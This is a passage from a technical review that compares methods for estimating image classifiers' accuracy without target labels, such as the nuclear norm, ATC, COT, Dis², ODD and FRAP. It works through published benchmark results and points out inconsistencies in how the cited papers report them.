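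The assumption holds less reliably for models that share a pretrained network. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares groups of classifiers made from the same copy of CLIP by varying the random starting point of the last layer, the order of the training data or the subset of data used. Only random starting points reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Classifiers in the other groups agreed with each other almost as often on target data as on source data, so their agreement did not reflect the fall in accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the mean percentage error was 14.6% with random starting points, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different subsets.

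### Bounding the error with a critic

A hospital may want to know how bad accuracy could be, rather than get the best single guess. Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², gives an upper limit on the error rate:

1. Train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data.
2. Subtract the critic's rate of disagreement on source data from its rate on target data. The result is the disagreement discrepancy, Δ.
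3. Add Δ to the first classifier's source error, along with an allowance for sampling error.

$$\text{err}_T \le \text{err}_S + \Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target images, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong because the samples are unrepresentative. If the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees on 2% of source images and 27% of target images, the limit is 35% before adding the allowance. With δ at 1%, the allowance is 10.7 percentage points for 1,000 source and 1,000 target images, and 3.4 points for 10,000 of each.

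If the true labels replaced the critic, source error plus Δ would equal the target error. The limit therefore holds if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible even for a simple linear critic, because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier, while the true labels were not chosen to make it fail. The assumption is less plausible after domain-adversarial training, which makes the network's representations of source and target images similar and so limits how differently the critic can treat them.

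Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found a flaw in how Dis² trains the critic. Where source and target images are similar, training rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing with the classifier, which makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore trained another small classifier to tell source images from target images, and weighted each target image's contribution to the critic's disagreement by its estimated probability of being a target image. Target images that resemble source images therefore count less.

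They tested the change on ten image datasets and one text dataset. These results exclude domain-adversarial training, and the Dis² and ODD critics use the classifier's logits:

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Share of accuracy estimates that were not too high |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |
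| Dis² without the sampling allowance | 10.0 | 68% |
| ODD without the sampling allowance | 9.4 | 49% |

COT is the only measure here that combines confidence with the spread of predictions. On average, its estimates were closer to the true accuracy than ODD's, but they were too high about three times in four, compared with about one time in fourteen for ODD. A hospital that can't risk an overestimate would reasonably prefer ODD. The comparison didn't include the nuclear norm.

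ODD's gain is clearer with the allowance. Without it, ODD's error was only half a point lower than that of Dis², and far more of its estimates were too high. Rosenfeld and Garg had also reported a lower error, 8.3 points, for Dis² without the allowance, on a slightly different set of shifts. After domain-adversarial training, the limits from ODD and Dis² held only about three-quarters of the time.

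### A foundation model as a second opinion

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data for many uses. If it makes different mistakes from the classifier, it can distinguish images that the classifier treats alike. Li and colleagues, in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, for this purpose. Their method, FRAP, has four steps:

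1. Run the foundation model on the target images, and choose a temperature that makes its probabilities match the classifier's as closely as possible overall.
2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability, and add up the products to get a score.
4. Count an image as an error if its score falls below a threshold, which comes from labelled source data as in ATC.

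Two images could both have the row (0.9, 0.1) in matrix B. If the foundation model gives (0.8, 0.2) for the first, the averaged row is about (0.85, 0.15) and the score is 0.78. If it gives (0.2, 0.8) for the second, the averaged row is about (0.57, 0.43) and the score is 0.56. With a threshold of 0.70, FRAP would count only the second image as an error, although the classifier's outputs are the same for both.

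Over 18 groups of target datasets, the mean absolute error was 6.5 points for FRAP with CLIP, 6.7 for COTT, 7.3 for FRAP with SigLIP, 7.7 for COT and about 8.5 for ATC. The comparison again left out the nuclear norm. FRAP's small lead over COTT depends on the four groups of CIFAR datasets. Without them, the average error is 6.9 points for FRAP with CLIP and 5.2 for COTT, so COTT, which uses one model's outputs and a class mix, was better on most of the benchmark.

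Li and colleagues also tested FRAP with random predictions in place of the foundation model's, and the error was 8.1 points. Using CLIP therefore reduced the error by only about 1.6 points, and most of FRAP's performance came from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points, worse than FRAP with either CLIP or random predictions. The best version used SigLIP with a fixed temperature and had an error of 5.7 points. The choice of foundation model and temperature therefore matters, but a user without target labels has no reliable way to make it.

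### Evaluators that learn from past models

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, take the extra information from models whose accuracy is already known. Their MetaEvaluator is a small neural network that estimates a model's accuracy from three distances between the model's features on its training data and on the target data, and from a list of 512 numbers that represents the model.

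During training, MetaEvaluator learns how accuracy changes with these distances across a pool of reference models. For a new model, it adjusts only the 512 numbers, using labelled datasets on which the model's accuracy is known. Pham and colleagues generated about 2.5 million images with controlled changes in lighting, material, camera, background and context, and 3.4 million questions paired with database queries. Generating the data cost under $1,000. Data construction and training took about three hours, and each new model then takes one or two minutes.

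On five image classifiers outside the reference pool, Pham and colleagues' learned network had a mean absolute error of 3.8 points, compared with 16.6 for DoC and 17.5 for ATC. A simpler method that averaged the model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets had an error of 9.7 points, so the network does more than look up similar cases. Pham and colleagues did not compare the network with COT, the nuclear norm or any other joint measure. ATC's error was about twice as large as in the FRAP experiments, so the test may have been unusually hard for confidence methods.

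MetaEvaluator depends on new models and shifts resembling those it was trained on. Its error rose from 3.1 points when the reference pool covered at least 75% of the test architectures to 7.5 points when it covered less than 25%. Lines fitted on synthetic shifts have a similar weakness.

### When does a second signal add anything?

Changing the input slightly and checking whether the prediction stays the same can also provide a second signal from the same model. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether this helps find errors on single images, which is a different task from estimating accuracy on a dataset. They rotated each image by two degrees, changed its brightness and contrast, added noise, blurred it and compressed it. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stayed the same with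 how little the confidence changed.

They prove that a change can flip the prediction only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2$$

where γ is the gap between the two largest logits and Δz is the change in all the logits. A flip often just means that the gap was small, which the original output already shows. Consistency adds information only if, among images with the same original output, correct and incorrect predictions move by different amounts. On unaltered images they barely did. At a fixed gap, the size of the movement separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.515. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random error, so 0.5 is chance.

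Across 16 image classifiers, the consistency score had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the largest softmax probability, and took 8 to 15 times as much computing. A prediction can also be stable but wrong. A ResNet-18 on retinal scans kept its predicted class in 91% of the checks but was right on only 63% of images.

Consistency did help where confidence was misleading. It detected errors better than the logit gap on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but not on unfamiliar kinds of shift. It also separated ordinary images from images altered to fool the network, with an AUROC of 0.83, while the largest probability scored 0.37, worse than chance. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but fewer of these attacks succeeded.

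Diversity is a property of a whole dataset, so these results do not apply to it directly, but the same standard does. Among datasets on which a model has the same average confidence, diversity is useful only if it differs between those where the model is accurate and those where it is not.

### The cost of more information

Supporters of joint measures can reply that every remedy needs something a practitioner may not have.

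| Method | Requirements besides the model's outputs on target data |
|---|---|
| Nuclear norm, IM | None |
| COT | An expected class mix |
| ALine-D | The target images, at least two more models, labelled source data |
| Dis², ODD | Labelled source data and a trained critic; ODD also needs a classifier that separates source from target |
| FRAP | The target images, a foundation model, labelled source data |
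| MetaEvaluator | A pool of models with known accuracy, many labelled datasets, features from the new model's training data |
| Perturbation consistency | The target images and six more runs of the model on each |

These remedies can take a lot of computation. For example, Mishra and Liu trained 30 critics for each dataset and kept the one with the largest discrepancy. The remedies also rely on their own assumptions, and COTT's results against FRAP show that using an outside model does not guarantee a better estimate.

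This is a good argument for trying a joint measure first, but B's accuracy is not identifiable from such a measure, however easy it is to compute. Labelling some target images does make it identifiable. If a model is 80% accurate on the target data, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen labelled images has a standard deviation of 4 points, whatever the shift. It is typically off by about 3 points, which is less than half of FRAP's average error. Pham and colleagues have in mind cases where privacy rules, expert fees or fast-changing data make labelling even 100 images impractical. In other cases, anyone who can obtain a pool of reference models can probably get 100 labels too.

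## Does diversity add information when one model meets many test sets?

Diversity can most easily add information to confidence when one model is evaluated on many test sets, because the model's constant overconfidence doesn't change the order of the scores and most of the test sets have balanced classes.

### The first results

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested twelve classifiers, six on ImageNet, three on CIFAR-10 and three on the CUB-200 birds. They ran each classifier on 95 corrupted versions of its test set and fitted a straight line between each score and the true accuracy. These are the average R² values:

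| Test images | Average confidence | Average entropy | ATC | DoC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| CUB-200 | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.989 |

The nuclear norm had the highest R² for all twelve classifiers. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though, it improved the linear fit much more than the ranking of the datasets. Average Spearman's ρ was 0.976 for ATC and 0.989 for the nuclear norm on ImageNet, and 0.991 and 0.995 on CIFAR-10, so either method would work about equally well for judging which of two hospitals a classifier handles worse. The gap in ρ was large only on CUB-200, where ATC scored 0.908 and the nuclear norm 0.997.

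Two of the four baselines, DoC and average confidence, are also nearly the same measure. For a fixed model, source accuracy and source confidence don't change with the target dataset, so DoC equals average confidence plus a constant. The two must have the same ρ, and their R² values differ only because Deng and colleagues scaled the axes nonlinearly. In an appendix, they compared the nuclear norm with two quite different methods, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. R² was 0.990 for the nuclear norm, 0.974 for ALine-D, which needs several models, and 0.973 for ProjNorm, which retrains the network on each target dataset and measures how far its weights move.

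Most of the nuclear norm's advantage on the CUB-200 bird images comes from one network, ResNet-101. Its accuracy had an R² of 0.303 with average confidence, 0.351 with ATC and 0.987 with the nuclear norm. Without this network, ATC's average R² would rise from 0.727 to 0.916, while the nuclear norm's would stay at 0.99. But a practitioner has no obvious way to tell in advance that ResNet-101 will be difficult and the smaller ResNet-50, where average confidence had an R² of 0.836, will not.

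A confident collapse like the one in Matrix B could produce this result. Deng and colleagues didn't examine the network's predictions in detail, but their 2025 tests support the idea. Class transport distance, which uses only the predicted classes and not their confidence, had an R² of 0.966 for the same network. The network's predictions evidently became more uneven as its accuracy fell, while its confidence followed accuracy only loosely.

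They report that the confidence methods often underestimated accuracy on difficult versions of CIFAR-10 and CUB-200. This fits the account less well, because a confident collapse should make those methods overestimate accuracy. Some of the nuclear norm's advantage may therefore have another cause, such as a curved relation between confidence and accuracy that a straight line fits badly.

### Twelve measures in 2025

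In the 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues compared twelve measures. They dropped three of the ImageNet classifiers and added two versions of CLIP. They also added ImageNet-3D, which has six kinds of corruption at five severities. These corruptions account for each scene's depth, so fog, for example, can thicken with distance. The table gives average R² values, with the overall averages as printed in the paper.

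| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Joint measures* | | | | | |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| COT | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.971 |
| IM | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.899 |
| *Diversity alone* | | | | | |
| Class transport distance | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
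| Class entropy | 0.951 | 0.641 | 0.873 | 0.903 | 0.914 |
| *Confidence alone* | | | | | |
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.891 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 | 0.882 |
| DoC | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.953 | 0.865 |
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.956 | 0.863 |
| Average entropy | 0.888 | 0.769 | 0.831 | 0.916 | 0.851 |
| Average energy (from raw logits) | 0.884 | 0.796 | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.795 |

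Some of the overall figures are not the averages of the four columns. IM should have about 0.944 and ATC about 0.877, which changes little. The error for class entropy is more serious. Its columns average 0.842, not 0.914, and its ImageNet-3D figure is also too high, since the five classifiers there average 0.851. After these corrections, class entropy falls below ATC, MaNo and even plain average confidence. Class transport distance is then the only one of the two diversity measures that beats all the confidence measures overall.

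The nuclear norm and COT still rank highest overall, but ATC had a higher R² than the nuclear norm in six of the table's 16 combinations of a classifier and a family of test sets, including all five on ImageNet-3D. Its lead was never more than 0.016. In the other combinations, ATC's R² was sometimes much lower, at 0.461 for ResNet-101 on the bird test sets and 0.409 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C. The nuclear norm's R² never fell below 0.964.

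Averages hide this pattern. On ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm leads ATC by 0.981 to 0.859, but without ConvNeXt the figures would be 0.985 and 0.972. So for most classifiers the nuclear norm brings a small gain or a small loss, but it also protects against the occasional case where confidence fails to predict accuracy. I would still choose it if the 2025 numbers were the only evidence, because the user can't predict when confidence will fail.

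On ImageNet-3D, ATC had an R² of 0.982 for ConvNeXt, so the classifier alone does not explain the problem. Whether confidence predicts accuracy well depends on the combination of model and shift, and good results on one family of corruptions are only weak evidence of good results on another.

### Adding diversity to the same confidence measure

The nuclear norm and ATC differ in too many ways for comparing their scores to show what diversity contributes. Two other pairs in the table give a cleaner comparison because the measures in each pair differ only by a diversity term. IM is negative average entropy plus class entropy, and COT is average confidence minus a mismatch penalty.

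| Test images | Average entropy | With diversity (IM) | Average confidence | With diversity (COT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.986 |
| CUB-200 | 0.769 | 0.953 | 0.772 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.831 | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet-3D | 0.916 | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.964 |

IM had a higher R² than average entropy in all 16 combinations, and COT had a higher R² than average confidence in 13. The three exceptions were ViT, DenseNet and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-3D, where average confidence had an R² of at least 0.969 and COT's was lower by at most 0.017. In a similar comparison in the 2023 study, adding class entropy raised the average ρ from 0.968 to 0.982 on ImageNet, from 0.988 to 0.994 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.885 to 0.995 on the birds.

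This is the best evidence that diversity adds information in fixed-model tests. It doesn't depend on the nuclear norm's peculiarities or ATC's threshold. The improvement is largest where confidence does worst, as it should be if diversity detects failures that confidence misses. However, the test favors COT because Deng and colleagues had it assume an even class mix, which the corrupted datasets have.

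Adding diversity to a confidence measure does not guarantee that it will predict accuracy well. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, average entropy had an R² of 0.355 and class entropy 0.813, but IM, which combines them, had only 0.449. IM adds the two quantities in the same units, so the one that varies more between datasets dominates, even if it is less informative. That probably explains the low R² here. The nuclear norm and COT had R² values of 0.967 and 0.957 for the same classifier and images, so how a measure combines confidence and diversity matters a good deal.

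### What a temperature of 0.4 does

The softmax temperature of 0.4 that Deng and colleagues used in 2023 has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 2.5 and then rescaling the row so that it adds up to 1:

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j^{2.5}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} p_l^{2.5}}$$

The low temperature has a much stronger effect with many classes than with two. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives its first choice a probability of 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 evenly among the remaining 999 classes. The low temperature raises the first choice to 0.9997. But if the classifier gives 0.5 to each of two classes and nothing to the rest, both stay at 0.5. The low temperature therefore removes probability spread thinly over many classes but keeps the uncertainty between classes with similar, high probabilities.

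That may be why it helped every method. Small probabilities spread across hundreds of classes lower average confidence but may have little to do with whether the first choice is right.

The temperature doesn't explain the nuclear norm's lead in 2023, because all the methods used the same temperature and the lead held at others. But a temperature of 0.4 does take average confidence and DoC far from their intended use as direct estimates of accuracy. Calibrating an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, which softens its probabilities, while 0.4 makes the network more overconfident. This does no harm if the score only has to correlate with accuracy.

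### Baselines that moved between the papers

Nine classifiers appear in both papers, tested on the same kinds of corrupted images. For eight of them, the R² of the nuclear norm is identical to three decimal places. Most of the confidence results changed, some greatly.

| Classifier and images | Average confidence, 2023 → 2025 | ATC, 2023 → 2025 | Nuclear norm, 2023 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-C | 0.894 → 0.543 | 0.888 → 0.409 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
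| DenseNet, ImageNet-C | 0.938 → 0.963 | 0.961 → 0.977 | 0.995 → 0.995 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.973 → 0.932 | 0.984 → 0.939 | 0.988 → 0.995 |
| ResNet-101, CUB-200 | 0.303 → 0.533 | 0.351 → 0.461 | 0.987 → 0.987 |

Deng and colleagues don't explain the changes. A different temperature could explain the changes in the baselines, and the 2025 paper defines its scores with ordinary softmax and doesn't mention a temperature of 0.4. But a new temperature would have changed the nuclear norm results too. They may have recomputed the baselines under new settings and kept most of the old nuclear norm results. If so, the 2025 paper compares the nuclear norm and the confidence measures under different settings.

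The changes don't all favour the nuclear norm. Average confidence improved for DenseNet and for ResNet-101, the classifier on which it had done worst. But for ConvNeXt, the nuclear norm's lead over ATC grew from 0.079 to 0.558, and this one result accounts for most of its lead on ImageNet-C in 2025. The 2023 figures are safer for this comparison because all the methods shared a temperature. The nuclear norm still leads in them, by a smaller margin on ImageNet and a larger one on the birds.

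### The same photographs, 95 times over

Each family of corrupted datasets contains the same photographs in the same class proportions, and stronger corruption usually lowers accuracy, confidence and diversity together. The 95 datasets therefore vary much less than datasets from 95 hospitals would. The R² values measure how well a line fits the datasets used to draw it, so they don't show how large its errors would be on new ones. Neither paper gives its errors in percentage points of accuracy.

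In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested the lines on 200 more versions of CIFAR-10, each with three corruptions of random strength drawn from ten kinds that look unlike those in CIFAR-10-C. The new datasets lay around the old lines for all four methods they plotted, and the nuclear norm predicted accuracy better than the other methods where accuracy was low. Xie and colleagues ran a harder test in the MaNo paper. They fitted lines on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-18 and applied them to corrupted copies of ImageNet-V2, so both the photographs and the corruptions were new. The new points for average confidence followed a different trend from the original ones. The nuclear norm's points deviated somewhat from its line, and MaNo's stayed close to theirs.

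There is less evidence on natural shifts. The 2023 study includes ten natural datasets (six for ImageNet, three for CIFAR-10 and one for the birds), but they appear only as marked points on plots and are not included in the R² values.

ObjectNet is the most awkward of the ten because Deng and colleagues describe it as a success in the main text but as a consistent failure in the appendix. The 2025 paper repeats the favourable account, this time with a plot for DenseNet, and omits the warning about confident mistakes.

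If the appendix is right, a line fitted on corrupted images would overestimate accuracy on ObjectNet. This error would be more worrying than one on another kind of blur, because ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds are closer to what a deployed classifier encounters than most digital noise is.

The plots are harder to interpret for ObjectNet because it shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and Deng and colleagues dropped the logits of all the others. This removes possible alternatives to the predicted class and changes the scale of the normalised nuclear norm. A model that confidently puts every image in one class scores 0.032 with 1,000 classes and 0.094 with 113. A line fitted on the full set of classes may therefore not apply to ObjectNet, even if the model fails there in the usual way.

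### Where the nuclear norm weakens

*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with MaNo, uses gradients to estimate accuracy. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to a network's weights that would reduce its error fastest. The method first gives every target image a provisional label, which is the predicted class if its probability exceeds 0.5 and a random class otherwise. It then computes the gradient for the network's last layer and uses the gradient's size as the score, on the theory that a network needs a larger correction on data it handles badly.

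They compared this score with the nuclear norm on three residual networks. The table gives the average R² values they report.

| Target data | Kind of shift | Nuclear norm | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Corruption | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Corruption | 0.968 | 0.976 |
| Entity-13 | New subclasses, corrupted | 0.989 | 0.966 |
| Entity-30 | New subclasses, corrupted | 0.989 | 0.959 |
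| Camelyon17 | New hospitals | 0.916 | 0.998 |
| Office-Home | New visual styles | 0.730 | 0.837 |

The nuclear norm does very well on the datasets made by corrupting images, and it beats the gradient score on the two sets with new subclasses. On Office-Home its R² falls to 0.730, slightly below the 0.768 for average confidence. ATC, another confidence measure, reaches only 0.480 there, so confidence measures do not consistently beat the nuclear norm.

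The Office-Home result needs some care because it is not a pure fixed-model test. Xie and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the four styles. Testing each network on the other three styles gives 12 results, and the published rank correlations match that number, so each R² seems to mix four networks, which may differ in how overconfident they are. A score could track each network's accuracy well and still have a poor R² across the pooled results. The Camelyon17 figures deserve even less weight because nearly every method has a ρ of exactly 1, which suggests that only a handful of datasets were ranked.

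Softmax may also account for part of the drop on Office-Home, since the nuclear norm did better there with MaNo's normalisation. The drop is still large enough to matter, and it occurs on the kind of shift that the 2023 and 2025 studies measured least.

COT did better than the nuclear norm under natural shifts. In the MaNo experiments on residual networks, Xie and colleagues included COT alongside the other scores:

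| Target data | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.437 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Office-Home | 0.768 | 0.730 | 0.781 |
| DomainNet | 0.671 | 0.805 | 0.894 |
| RR1-WILDS | 0.937 | 0.877 | 0.953 |

COT had a higher R² than average confidence on all four groups of datasets, but the nuclear norm did on only two. This suggests that diversity remains useful beyond synthetic corruption, at least for residual networks, and that the nuclear norm is not always the best way to use it.

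Xie and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with two newer architectures, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, on six groups of datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, PACS, Office-Home, Entity-13 and Entity-30). Average confidence had a higher R² than the nuclear norm in nine of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset group, and a higher R² than COT in eight. The widest gap between average confidence and the nuclear norm was for ConvNeXt on Office-Home, at 0.784 against 0.514. In 2023 tests on corrupted ImageNet images, the nuclear norm had done better for both architectures. Corrupted copies of the source images may therefore favour the wrong score, so before relying on the nuclear norm for a transformer or a ConvNeXt, it would be safer to compare it with average confidence on some labelled data that resembles the expected shift.

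## Do joint measures rank different models correctly?

Ranking different models is harder for joint measures because each model has its own degree of overconfidence. Two large studies from 2025 tested this, and on average the nuclear norm ranked models better than ATC in one and worse in the other. Deng and colleagues report an average Spearman's ρ of 0.883 for the nuclear norm and 0.760 for ATC. The results of Yu and colleagues average about 0.46 for the nuclear norm and 0.68 for ATC.

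### Where the nuclear norm came out ahead

Deng and colleagues took 180 networks from TIMM, a public library of image models, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They added 90 vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. They used smaller pools for other data, including 65 networks for CIFAR-10 and 45 for Camelyon17's tissue patches. The table gives ρ for 5 of their 12 measures on 11 of their 13 target datasets. The other two datasets, ImageNet-A and iWildCam, have unbalanced classes.

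| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | Class transport distance | COT | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.709 | 0.994 | 0.506 | 0.828 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 0.862 | 0.981 | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.828 | 0.950 | 0.740 | 0.872 | 0.942 |
| ObjectNet | 0.883 | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet, heavy blur | 0.816 | 0.937 | 0.966 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
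| CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected) | 0.833 | 0.992 | 0.847 | 0.867 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected) | 0.833 | 0.992 | 0.953 | 0.872 | 0.885 |
| CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 plus ImageNet images) | 0.651 | 0.949 | 0.869 | 0.705 | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy noise | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.939 |
| DomainNet | 0.598 | 0.706 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.572 | 0.682 | 0.772 |

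ATC had a higher ρ than the nuclear norm on seven of the 13 datasets. The nuclear norm has the higher average because it did much better on two datasets, the noisy CIFAR-10 images and Camelyon17. On the other 11, ATC averages 0.92 and the nuclear norm 0.90. Deng and colleagues' averaging method also favors the nuclear norm slightly. They take the mean of three group averages, so each of the three WILDS datasets counts twice as much as each of the six ImageNet ones. A plain mean over the 13 datasets is 0.89 for the nuclear norm and 0.80 for ATC.

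The paper's conclusion that joint measures "consistently outperform" the others is too strong. IM, also a joint measure, averaged only 0.677, below both ATC and DoC. A better argument for the nuclear norm is that it never failed badly. Its lowest ρ was 0.727, while ATC's was 0.111. This matters because someone choosing among models for a new hospital has no labels to check whether a measure is ranking them well.

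On the noisy images, class transport distance, which ignores confidence, was the best measure. The networks evidently differed in how heavily their predictions were concentrated in a few classes, and their confidence was a very poor indicator of this.

Comparing COT with average confidence is again cleaner than comparing the nuclear norm with ATC, because COT and average confidence differ only by the mismatch penalty. COT had the higher ρ on 12 of the 13 datasets, all except iWildCam. So diversity adds information beyond confidence alone for ranking models, at least in these pools.

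Two entries in the table need some caution. The results for average confidence, average entropy, average energy and ATC agree to three decimal places on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, although the two datasets contain different photographs. The experiment's description lists only CIFAR-10.2, so part of one row may be a copy of the other. Deng and colleagues also give 0.111 for ATC on Camelyon17, while Tu and colleagues gave -0.111 a year earlier with a pool of the same size. Average confidence scored 0.192 in both papers, so the 0.111 may be missing a minus sign, though ATC failed on Camelyon17 either way.

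### Where ATC came out ahead

For their benchmark, ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues ran ten methods on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. The ImageNet pool has 109 networks from Torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch software. They give averages for each dataset but not for each method. These are the averages for seven of the methods over all the datasets, and over the 26 that remain after removing Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert:

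| Method | All 29 datasets | Without the three | Uses source examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.68 | 0.73 | yes |
| Agreement between models | 0.67 | 0.74 | yes |
| COTT | 0.59 | 0.76 | yes |
| Nuclear norm | 0.46 | 0.46 | no |
| COT | 0.36 | 0.50 | class proportions only |
| MaNo | 0.34 | 0.38 | no |
| DoC | 0.26 | 0.27 | yes |

The nuclear norm beat ATC on only seven of the 29 datasets. Three were Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, and the others were PACS, TerraInc (animals at new camera locations), Camelyon17 and ImageNet-Vid (video frames). On ImageNet-Vid, ρ was 0.712 for the nuclear norm and -0.095 for ATC. On Camelyon17, it was 0.632 against 0.296. The two studies therefore agree about Camelyon17, which makes it the most convincing case for using the nuclear norm to rank models.

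COTT is also a joint measure, and without the three difficult datasets it has the highest average ρ of the ten methods. But its lead over ATC is fragile. COTT had the higher ρ on 14 of the 26 datasets, and removing ImageNet-Vid as well leaves both methods with an average of 0.76.

On ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm's average ρ was 0.989 in the 2023 fixed-model tests, but only 0.596 when Yu and colleagues used it to rank different networks on the most severely corrupted images. ATC's ρ fell much less, from 0.976 to 0.933.

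Some of the pools are less varied than their size suggests. For PACS and Office-Home, each set of 30 models combines two architectures, three sources of pretrained weights and five random seeds. A measure can therefore get a fairly high ρ by correctly ordering the six combinations of architecture and weights, even if it can't order the five models within each combination. The CIFAR-10 pool has 57 networks but only 19 architectures, each with three seeds.

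### Test sets with only one true class

Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert test models that have learned a misleading association. In the Waterbirds training data, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and in CelebA, most people with blond hair are women. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues used the subgroup on which models usually do worst as the target data. These subgroups were 642 images of waterbirds on land, 180 images of blond men and 661 chest X-rays of female patients who were ill.

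| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.052 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.449 | 0.498 | 0.327 |
| COT | -0.960 | -0.922 | -0.786 |
| COTT | -0.883 | -0.825 | -0.853 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to the misleading associations. A model that has linked blond hair to women will confidently classify a blond man as not blond, so confidence methods will count the prediction as probably correct. To test this, they ranked models separately on each of the seven categories in PACS, where every test set also has a single true class but no such association. Five methods worked well there, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79: ATC, DoC, MaNo, agreement and neighbourhood invariance, which measures how stable predictions are when the images change slightly.

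That is good evidence about ATC. But Yu and colleagues left the joint measures out of this check because those measures need a variety of true classes, and for COT the single class is enough to explain the failure. Suppose 20% of the source examples are waterbirds, and a fully certain model labels a share *a* of the target images as waterbirds. Since they all are waterbirds, its accuracy is *a*. COT expects 20%, so it estimates

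$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{COT} = 1 - \lvert a - 0.2\rvert$$

COT estimates 80% accuracy for a model that is right on 40% of the images and 30% for one that is right on 90%. It should therefore rank models above 20% accuracy in exactly the reverse order, and the observed ranking was very nearly reversed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that COT and COTT assume only a small change in class proportions and that the comparison may be unfair to these methods.

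For the same fully certain model, the nuclear norm is (√a + √(1 − a))/√2. It rises until accuracy reaches 50% and then falls, so a model with 90% accuracy scores 0.89 and one with 50% accuracy scores 1. The nuclear norm's positive correlations with accuracy on these three datasets may therefore depend on how many of the models were less than 50% accurate.

### 0.939 and 0.260 on the same photographs

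The larger puzzle is ImageNet-V2, which has balanced classes and a mild shift. The table compares the two studies on four ImageNet datasets. The first number in each cell comes from the pool of TIMM and vision-language models, and the second from the Torchvision pool.

| Target data | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.994 / 0.993 | 0.939 / 0.260 | 0.828 / 0.357 | 0.566 / 0.149 |
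| ImageNet-S | 0.981 / 0.961 | 0.975 / 0.500 | 0.951 / 0.582 | 0.834 / 0.343 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.950 / 0.742 | 0.942 / 0.325 | 0.872 / 0.404 | 0.898 / 0.414 |
| ObjectNet | 0.962 / 0.794 | 0.952 / 0.674 | 0.917 / 0.706 | 0.896 / 0.672 |

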